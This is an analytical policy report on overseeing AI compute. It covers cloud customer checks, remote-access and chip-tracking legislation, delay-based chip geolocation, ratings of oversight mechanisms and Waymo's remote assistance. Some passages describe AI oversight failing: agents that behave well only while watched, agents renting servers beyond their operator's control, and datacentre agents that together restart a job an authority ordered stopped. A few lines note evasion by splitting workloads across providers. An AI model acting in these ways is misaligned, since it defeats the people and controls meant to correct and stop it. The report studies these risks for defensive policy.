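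Identity checks can also fail. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claimed, as early as 2024, to produce convincing fake identity documents with AI. For risky customers, banks also investigate who really owns a company. Providers could afford to do the same if the rules covered only the few customers who rent very large numbers of chips.

### The law in 2026

The 2023 US executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. Commerce proposed a rule in early 2024 that would have covered every foreign customer of American cloud companies, whether or not they used AI. Critics thought the rule would harm privacy and American competitiveness while doing little to stop hackers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

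Congress has since concentrated on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. But according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), providers have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent chips abroad that it cannot buy.

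On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control such rentals. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that officials would first have to determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress.

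Supporters of the bill describe the current law differently. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that Commerce has no authority to require a licence for remote access. The think tank IAPS is more cautious in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, saying that current controls do not clearly cover rented chips. It also considers the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow.

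Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, on 26 June. It would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, as the news agency IANS reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would mainly help providers that already want to report.

European rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, but the reports cover the building, not its customers. Neither Britain's code of practice nor the EU's AI Act imposes duties based on how much inference a customer runs. None of these rules or bills would require a provider to find out whether a customer is running agents.

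### Judging a job from outside

A provider can use billing records to estimate how much computation a job used. It multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the hours of use and the share of the rated speed that such jobs usually reach. Setting that share to 100 per cent gives an upper limit. Counters on the chips and measurements of power use and data moving between machines give closer estimates.

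The same measurements help distinguish training from inference. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with heavy, regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Large-scale inference continually exchanges data with outside networks, and its power use tends to follow demand. In interviews, six compute providers told the researchers that companies often already collect such data to keep their machines working well.

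Software can sort computing jobs by type. Using records of more than 3,000 jobs, researchers trained a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Other researchers have classified different computing jobs with similar accuracy from power use alone. But researchers ran most of these jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers vary much more. If 10 jobs in 10,000 were reportable and errors fell evenly, a classifier with even a 5 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 500 ordinary jobs.

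Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies ask customers to declare what they intend to run, compare the declaration with the measurements, and have a person follow up any mismatch. A customer can disguise a job, for example by using the chips less efficiently, but the waste could cost millions of dollars on a large training run.

### A customer with a thousand agents

Suppose a company rents servers to run a thousand agents on an open-weight model similar to Kimi K2.6. Each agent writes 35 tokens a second and reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. A rack can run about 300 such agents, so the company needs four racks, or 288 chips. Over 30 days the provider bills it for about 207,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour.

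The provider can rule out a very large training run from the bill alone. Four racks equal about 670 H100s, each rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at full rated speed, they could perform only 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the month and would need about six months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The provider cannot work out the number of agents from the bill, because the same four racks could serve far more agents with shorter contexts. Internet traffic helps if the harness runs elsewhere and sends the whole context at each step. At about four bytes per token, the month's text would come to:

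| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Agents on four racks | Text received | Text sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 46 terabytes | 0.4 terabytes |
| 25,000 | 14,400 | 131 terabytes | 5 terabytes |
| 8,000 | 47,600 | 138 terabytes | 17 terabytes |

A provider that saw 46 terabytes arrive and less than half a terabyte leave could reasonably guess that the customer was running a model on very long texts, but it could not tell whether the customer was running a thousand agents or a service that summarises court records. If the customer also ran the harness on the rented servers, most of this text would not cross the provider's outside connection, where the provider would mainly see the agents' visits to websites and other services.

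Power use is also an ambiguous sign of whether chips are doing training or inference. Demand for chatbots falls at night when people sleep, but agents can work around the clock and keep chips as steadily busy as training does. Some training also looks like inference, because developers improve agents by having them attempt many tasks.

The provider can't tell from these measurements whether the agents are answering customers' complaints or writing fraudulent emails. It may notice connections to thousands of unfamiliar addresses, but a search engine makes those too, and encryption hides the content. Its records become much more useful after somebody complains. A victim can supply the internet address an attack came from, and the provider can match the address and time to an account. It can then reduce the customer's share of the four racks or switch all four off.

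### When the cloud company runs the model

The same company could instead send its agents' requests to a model that a cloud company hosts, through a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The cloud company then runs the inference and can technically read every request. Ansari based the ratings of twenty oversight mechanisms on what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer for this kind of use. The scale has four points:

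- Currently deployable means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use.
- Near-term means that the technology exists but needs two or three years of further work.
- Requires R&D means that important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative means that the mechanism exists only as an idea.

| Purpose | Currently deployable | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
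| Monitoring | Counting tokens per request; counting reasoning and reused text separately; recording the region that served a request; identifying the account behind it | Logging which parts of a model are active (near-term); measuring energy per request (speculative) |
| Verification | Signing agents' tool calls; reporting test results; logging the sources a model used; showing its reasoning | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran (near-term); mathematical proof of a computation (R&D); a certificate for each output (R&D) |
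| Enforcement | Licensing access; filtering outputs; restricting the region; limiting request rates; setting which actions agents may take; isolating their tools; suspending a deployment | None |

The fifteen deployable mechanisms exist mostly because companies need them for billing, preventing abuse and sharing out capacity. Requiring them by law would therefore cost little, but a regulator can't necessarily rely on them as evidence. For example, a provider's report of its own test results is only as trustworthy as the provider. Companies can also withdraw commercial features. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform, one of the products used to support the rating for test reports, to close on 30 November 2026.

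The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74, usually described as substantial. It falls to 0.53 if a near miss counts as a full disagreement, and changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Ansari also searched the companies' documents for keywords rather than reading them in full. The count of fifteen is probably about right, since it rests on products anyone can look up, but no second person rated how well the mechanisms resist abuse.

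Those ratings cover three levels of resources and four kinds of adversary: the model's developer, the company deploying it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen mechanisms are rated adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with a state's resources. Against a state that deploys its own agents, seventeen are rated inadequate and the other three only partly effective.

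These controls are weaker against a state, mainly because it can run the model in its own data centre, where no outside company meters or filters anything. Secure hardware and signed tool calls keep some value because cryptographic signatures are hard to forge, although a state might steal the keys. Ansari also counts rate limits as partly effective, arguing that a state must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state with enough chips doesn't need one.

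Retraining a model can remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Separate filters, request limits and account suspensions still work, as long as the person who retrained the model doesn't also control the servers.

Ansari counts ten mechanisms that cloud platforms can use as a main means of control, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for a group of cooperating countries and one for an industry that regulates itself. Google, for instance, keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when customers use certain advanced models on Vertex AI, including Claude Mythos, whatever the model's maker does with its own records.

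But most of these advantages depend on the platform running the model. With the company that rents four racks, the provider can only identify the customer, limit the number of chips, choose the region and suspend the account.

### Privacy, evasion and power

Monitoring individual requests is much more intrusive than recording chip-hours, and Ansari considers it closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether European and American privacy law would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

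Heim and colleagues would avoid most of the problem by covering only the largest corporate customers, relying on technical measurements, and having providers report only when they have grounds for suspicion. This is a good answer for large training runs but a weaker one for agents, because the measurements don't show whether an agent is harmful or useful, and officials will be tempted to ask for the content. Governments already demand this from cloud companies. Heim and colleagues cite American surveillance orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

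Customers might also divide their work among providers to stay below a reporting threshold, as money launderers divide a large payment into small ones. Heim and colleagues make a strong case that this would be difficult for training. If the threshold is slightly above the computing power used to train current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much as current models, a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten large providers. Few providers have enough chips, and machines at different providers would have to keep exchanging data.

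This reply fails for agents that work independently. The company with a thousand agents could place a hundred with each of ten providers and rent only about 24 chips from each, an unremarkable order. The providers could detect this by pooling their records, as long as the company used the same name with each of them. Pooling would require safeguards, because competitors would be sharing customer information.

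A customer who dislikes the checks can move to a provider in another country. Heim and colleagues propose that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their providers, much as access to American banks depends on following rules against money laundering. But the banking rules took about thirty years to spread to more than 200 jurisdictions, even though governments broadly agree on stopping terrorists from moving money. They agree much less about AI, and some may welcome customers who want to avoid the checks. The threat to withhold chips also works only while the United States and its allies make the best ones, and it could cost American chip companies sales.

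These rules would also give more power to a few large firms. Big providers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and some develop AI themselves. Google, for example, would have to verify its own use of chips and might also supervise competitors that rent from it. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, whistleblower protection, licences for providers and a way for customers to appeal. Appeals matter particularly because suppliers can already cut customers off for business reasons, as OpenClaw's users found in April. If a safety rule gave providers another reason to refuse service, customers would need a way to find out the real reason.

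### A licence for an agent's compute

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people affected by an agent decide how much computing power it gets. A digitally signed licence would carry a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip itself would check the licence, so the agent could not run past its budget even if the company deploying it wanted it to.

In each period, verified people spend a special voting currency for or against the agent. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of their contributions:

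support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Five supporters who each give 4 units produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces only 36. Because the formula favours broad support over wealth, the agent may run even though its opponent gave more than its supporters combined. The agent has no vote. It needs a minimum level of support and a clear lead over the opposition to start, but can continue with a smaller lead. A larger lead brings a larger budget, up to a safety ceiling that voters cannot raise.

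The formula works only if each voter is known to be a different person. If the opponent could pose as nine people who each gave 4 units, the opposition would rise from 36 to 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system prevents this. They think the main unsolved problem is that the agent may manipulate the people who vote on it, for instance by behaving well only while they are watching.

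The scheme suits agents that have a definable community, such as an agent that a town uses to manage public services, and it suits harms that people can see and reverse. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic harm, which should not be decided by a vote. The necessary chip features exist only as prototypes, and few companies would volunteer to let outsiders halt their products. A regulator might have to require the licence, or offer companies a cap on legal liability for adopting it.

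### Agents that rent or allocate chips

Payment and identity checks would also matter if an agent tried to rent servers for itself. An agent beyond its operator's control would still need hardware, and a provider normally expects someone to open an account and keep paying the bills. If the provider ties the account and payments to an identified person or company, that customer is answerable for what runs on the servers. Staff can contact the customer about odd usage, and investigators can trace a harmful agent to whoever paid for it. Deception can defeat these checks, but they give people several chances to notice a problem, and the provider can suspend the account while it investigates.

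A state could face a related problem with agents that it has deliberately put in charge of its data centres. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses a hypothetical system in which five agents handle planning, scheduling, security, identity checks and continuity of service. A civilian authority lawfully orders a dangerous job to stop. From the normal starting state, no agent can restart the job alone, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can. The agents don't need to conspire, because one agent's routine action can create the conditions in which another's ordinary rules restart the job.

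Sahoo and Shenk analysed one design by hand and ran no experiment, so their result doesn't show how often this would happen with real agents. It does show a flaw in approving agents one at a time, because each of the five would pass a test that began from the normal state. They recommend testing the agents' permissions in combination and making a stop order apply to later copies of a job as well as the original. The authority would also need an enforcement system that the agents can't block or alter, with its own staff, identity system and power supply.

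## The Chip Security Act: knowing where the chips are

A government that wants cloud companies to check their customers must first know which companies have the chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there, often through firms in other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill now in Congress, would require exported chips to include a way to check their location.

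Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, together they had slightly over half the computing power that OpenAI used for inference at the end of 2025. Based on the rack figures given earlier, they could run about 800,000 agents with long contexts on a model like Kimi K2.6.

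Official cases account for much less than the estimate. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At an assumed $35,000 for a chip and its share of the server, that would be about 70,000 chips, or a sixth of the estimate. These are only charges, but Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the chips' main designer, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with its chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

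### What exporters would have to do

Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's leading Republican sponsor, offered a detailed version in June 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips, and computers containing them, that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce names.

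The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The text accepts several kinds:

- Audits, in which people periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
- Attestations, in which an American company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for every chip. The American company must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
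- Location signals, in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server and the delay limits how far away it can be.

Commerce could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement, while a little-known local firm might have to accept both inspectors and signals.

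Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman admits having no legal experience, but the point is sound. An operator who had sold some of the chips could borrow others for the day of the audit, and only an auditor who checked each chip's identity would notice.

The requirements would leave out a lot of hardware. They exempt chips inside the United States and products not designed or marketed for data centres, including the gaming cards that run agents at home. They appear to cover chips already abroad only when someone moves the chips or passes them to a new user. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

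If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have the following deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exported chips | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
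| Decision to require stronger mechanisms | Two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Rehman compared the committee's March 2026 version, which has the same one-year and two-year limits, with the May 2025 original. The original gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms and one year to assess stronger ones. It also made Commerce require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the later versions only allow it to do so. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry explains the changes.

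The June text is also weaker on reporting. The committee's version required the final rule to include a duty to tell Commerce when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but under Huizenga's amendment the rule "may" include one. Commerce could therefore make companies check their chips without making them report the ones that fail.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of this kind in 2024. Rehman would make the record compulsory, because it could later help countries verify compliance with an AI treaty.

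### From a House committee to the defence bill

Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the bill in the House, where it was introduced on 15 May 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Later that year Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach it to the previous defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled debate on the Chip Security Act for 26 March 2026, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), and approved a version that month.

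In July, senators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains. The defence bill is an attractive place for them because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures.

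The measures gained support in the autumn after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. Negotiators may have changed the details since June, and the Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

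The same bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden. Requiring these licences would close much of the gap that lets Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy. Commerce had already announced a rule on remote access on 16 November, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

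### Measuring distance by delay

A location signal comes from an exchange between the chip and a server at a known place, called a landmark, so the chip doesn't have to report its own position. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The landmark then checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the exchange took.

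Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives a maximum distance of 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the maximum to about 1,000 kilometres. That smaller figure is reliable only if the signal travelled through fibre all the way. A smuggler could be farther away by using a chain of radio links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light.

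Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the chip within about 13 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

The test is much harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a landmark in the same city in under a millisecond to rule out a location across the border. Calculating the signature might take most of that time. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the limit set by each, but cables rarely run straight, and detours loosen those limits.

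An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply proves very little, because heavy traffic or a long cable route may have delayed it. A landmark should therefore send many challenges and use the fastest reply.

All this depends on a key that nobody can copy. If a smuggler had a copy, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer challenges in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Without one, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the real chip's signature, which would delay the reply. The smuggler could not collect signatures in advance either, because each challenge contains a number that nobody can predict.

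The landmarks also have to be secure and fairly close to the chip. A signal takes at least 136 milliseconds to travel through fibre from San Francisco to Singapore and back. At the full speed of light, it could reach a point more than 20,000 kilometres away and return in that time, so the delay would be consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth.

Finally, the chip has to be online. A smuggler can block the challenges so that the chip stops responding, but chips also stop responding when they break, sit in a warehouse or run on a closed network. If a million exported chips were under supervision and 1 per cent stopped responding in a month for innocent reasons, inspectors would have to distinguish those 10,000 cases from any smuggling.

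### Could it work?

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*. The paper compares ways of locating chips by how accurate and secure they are, whether outsiders can verify the result, and how easily they can repeat the check. It favours a central system of location signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

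CSET rates signals above other forms of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which owners mail their chips to an examiner. Signals also become cheaper than site visits as the number of chips grows, because one landmark can check many thousands of chips, while an inspector has to travel to each data centre.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, who carried out the assessment, conclude that the system is affordable, though not cheap. They think it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they warn that location checks have serious weaknesses that have received too little attention and reduce the checks' net value.

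They suggest letting companies try their own methods first, and then Commerce could require the best ones. A single body should know where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, because otherwise each owner could blame the next for a missing chip. They propose that an independent organisation certified by Commerce run the landmarks, since a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers.

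The chip industry has been more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that when he privately raised the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America summarises the interview in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

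Foster is one of the bill's main supporters, and he says Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The association represents companies that would have to pay for tracking and might lose sales. Some of the bill's supporters also have money at stake. Sputnik, citing NBC, reports that GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which all develop location technology, wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the bill.

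Nvidia's later conduct partly supports Foster. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later, according to IANS, it said it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool so that Commerce can audit the chips' identity and location.

But a tool can work well for customers who cooperate and still fail against smugglers who have physical control of the chips and plenty of time to tamper with them. Nvidia's representatives probably used "feasible" to mean that a tool would work for cooperative customers, while the association may have been thinking of smugglers. Huizenga's text would have Commerce estimate the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms on a large scale. That estimate would be more useful than either side's general assurances, but it could be two years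 away.

### From chips to agents

A location check can show which country a chip capable of running agents is in, but not whether it is running them. The chip in Singapore could respond in 10 milliseconds while idle, while forecasting the weather or while running agents that write fraudulent emails.

The location also would not reveal who was using the chip. In the opening statement reproduced in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every location check, so an investigator would need the cloud providers' customer and usage records to find the developers.

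A complete register would at least give an upper limit on the number of agents. If it showed that one country had 10,000 chips of the type used in GB200 racks, they would fill about 139 racks. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, those racks could support some 42,000 agents with long contexts or 1.7 million with short ones. A more efficient model would raise both numbers on the same chips.

How complete the tracking has to be depends on how many agents it would take to do harm. A rack of 72 chips has enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so even if only one rack in ten thousand goes untracked, a small group could have all the agents it needs. Running a million agents with long contexts would take about 3,300 racks, or 240,000 chips, even on the smaller Kimi K2.6. A tracking system with many gaps might still notice someone collecting that many.

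Location checks are therefore most useful against governments and companies that want to run very large numbers of agents. They would also help Commerce decide where to send inspectors and which buyers to refuse next time. They cannot recover a smuggled chip or stop the agents running on it.

### Chips that report or limit their work

Some researchers and politicians want the hardware to do more. One proposal is workload attestation, in which a secure part of the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the software and model weights the chip loads, and signs it. An inspector could compare this with the fingerprint of an approved model. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so the inspector would notice if someone had retrained the model to remove its safeguards. The chip could also sign a running count of its calculations, which would show how heavily the owner was using it.

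This would show some of what a chip's location doesn't, by identifying the model and narrowing down the amount of work. But the same model can serve a helpful agent or a criminal one, depending on the agent's instructions and tools. An owner could also run the approved model on registered chips and a different model on smuggled ones. By Ansari's rating, hardware that confirms which model ran still needs two or three years of work.

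Other proposals, such as the designs that Sastry and colleagues discussed, would go beyond reporting and limit what the chip does. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to pass a licence check before they could connect.

A licence that expired after a fixed period would stop a smuggled chip without anyone having to reach it. If licences lasted 30 days and honest owners renewed them daily, a chip that vanished would stop within 30 days, and honest owners could keep running through a 29-day outage of the licensing system. Two-day licences would stop smuggled chips much sooner, but an outage of little more than a day could shut down every data centre that relied on the system.

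That is one of the main security objections to a remote switch. Another is that anyone who stole the keys for issuing or cancelling licences could threaten thousands of data centres at once, including those that serve hospitals and banks. Requiring several parties to approve each decision would make theft harder, but it would also slow the response to a dangerous agent. Even if only authorised people could use it, the switch would be as blunt a tool as turning off a rented server.

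Governments outside the United States also object because Washington could use the switch against them during a trade dispute or a war. They already depend on American companies for chips and software updates, but a switch would make that dependence much more immediate. Some might buy Chinese chips instead, even if they were slower, and American officials would then lose both the switch and the location data.

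Huizenga's text largely avoids these objections. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence that disables chips outside a permitted area, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But it also directs Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of exported chips and lets the department require stronger mechanisms later. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that a chip sold with a location check today might, in a few years, need Washington's permission to run.

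## Waymo: seventy people assisting three thousand driverless cars

A data-centre chip that loses its licence stops calculating. If the chip is driving a taxi, someone also has to move the taxi off the road. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. An onboard computer drives each taxi, and a small staff elsewhere responds when the computer requests help.

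### How the car and its assistants share control

The onboard system steers, brakes and makes every decision that cannot wait. When it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a request to remote assistance. An available assistant with the right certification looks at the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

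Assistants take requests from any car instead of watching particular ones. Each exchange usually lasts seconds, and then the assistant returns to a pool to take the next request. Waymo also says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A few dozen people can therefore support thousands of cars, whereas it would take about 126,000 people to read everything that 10,000 software agents write.

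Waymo's ordinary assistants cannot move a car remotely. Only its Event Response Team can, and all of that team's members work in the United States. They can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at a fixed steering angle, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, they had never done this outside training. The team also handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. If a car is stuck anywhere else, someone usually has to retrieve it in person.

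Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the assistants' role accurately, but the company has much more power over its cars than the assistants do. It can end the taxi service in a city, tell every car to pull over and park, or call the whole fleet back to its depots. Each car's software decides how to carry out these orders safely. If a car loses its connection to the assistants, it can keep driving until it finds somewhere to stop.

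### One assistant for every 43 cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the response team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, which is about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty if rides were spread evenly through the week. About half the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

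The fleet has grown since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, cites press reports of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, with 8,000 expected by the end of the year and about 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure. If it still had 70 people on duty, each would support about 60 cars. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 people.

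Waymo expects to need fewer than that because better software has reduced the number of requests per mile. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the company treats the request rate as a trade secret.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that develop driverless vehicles. His office published the replies in a single file, which opens with the letter from the trucking company Aurora (Interiano, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). His staff then asked follow-up questions and set out their conclusions in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

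| Company | Where the assistants work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
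| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the response team's 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Of the seven companies, only Waymo said how many assistants it had on duty. May Mobility mentioned a "relatively small number". None of the seven would say how often its vehicles need help.

Tesla gives its staff the most control. They can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it slowly out of the way, but only after all other options have failed. Tesla argues in its letter that this avoids waiting for a first responder or field staff to arrive. This control also means an intruder who got into the system might be able to move a car, which Aurora says is impossible with its trucks.

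Markey's office criticised Waymo for being the only company that uses assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lack a US driving licence. Those in the Philippines hold local licences, and Waymo says it trains them in US road rules. The investigation also found that each company had set its own maximum acceptable delay, because no federal standard exists.

The concern about network delay is probably overstated. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An assistant takes seconds to answer, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay from Manila makes little difference to a car that has already stopped.

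All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions from remote assistants. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist in its path whatever the assistant says. The car may be less able to catch an assistant's mistake about what a sign or signal means, since the software requests help when it cannot interpret the situation itself.

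Markey's office concluded that the companies were much too secretive and that policymakers should set standards for remote assistance before the fleets grow further. It did not examine whether any company had enough assistants to handle an emergency, even though an emergency had already occurred in San Francisco.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began failing around noon. Over the next eleven hours, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, according to the company's January filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

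Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it also sends an assistant a request to confirm that the car may go. The company introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

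The system coped for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back because its own depots had lost power. Around 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended the service and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back.

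One resident told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Transport Topics reports that a passenger in a stuck car tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked.

At a city hearing in March, summarised by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, officials said that at least three Waymos had directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response from Waymo. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

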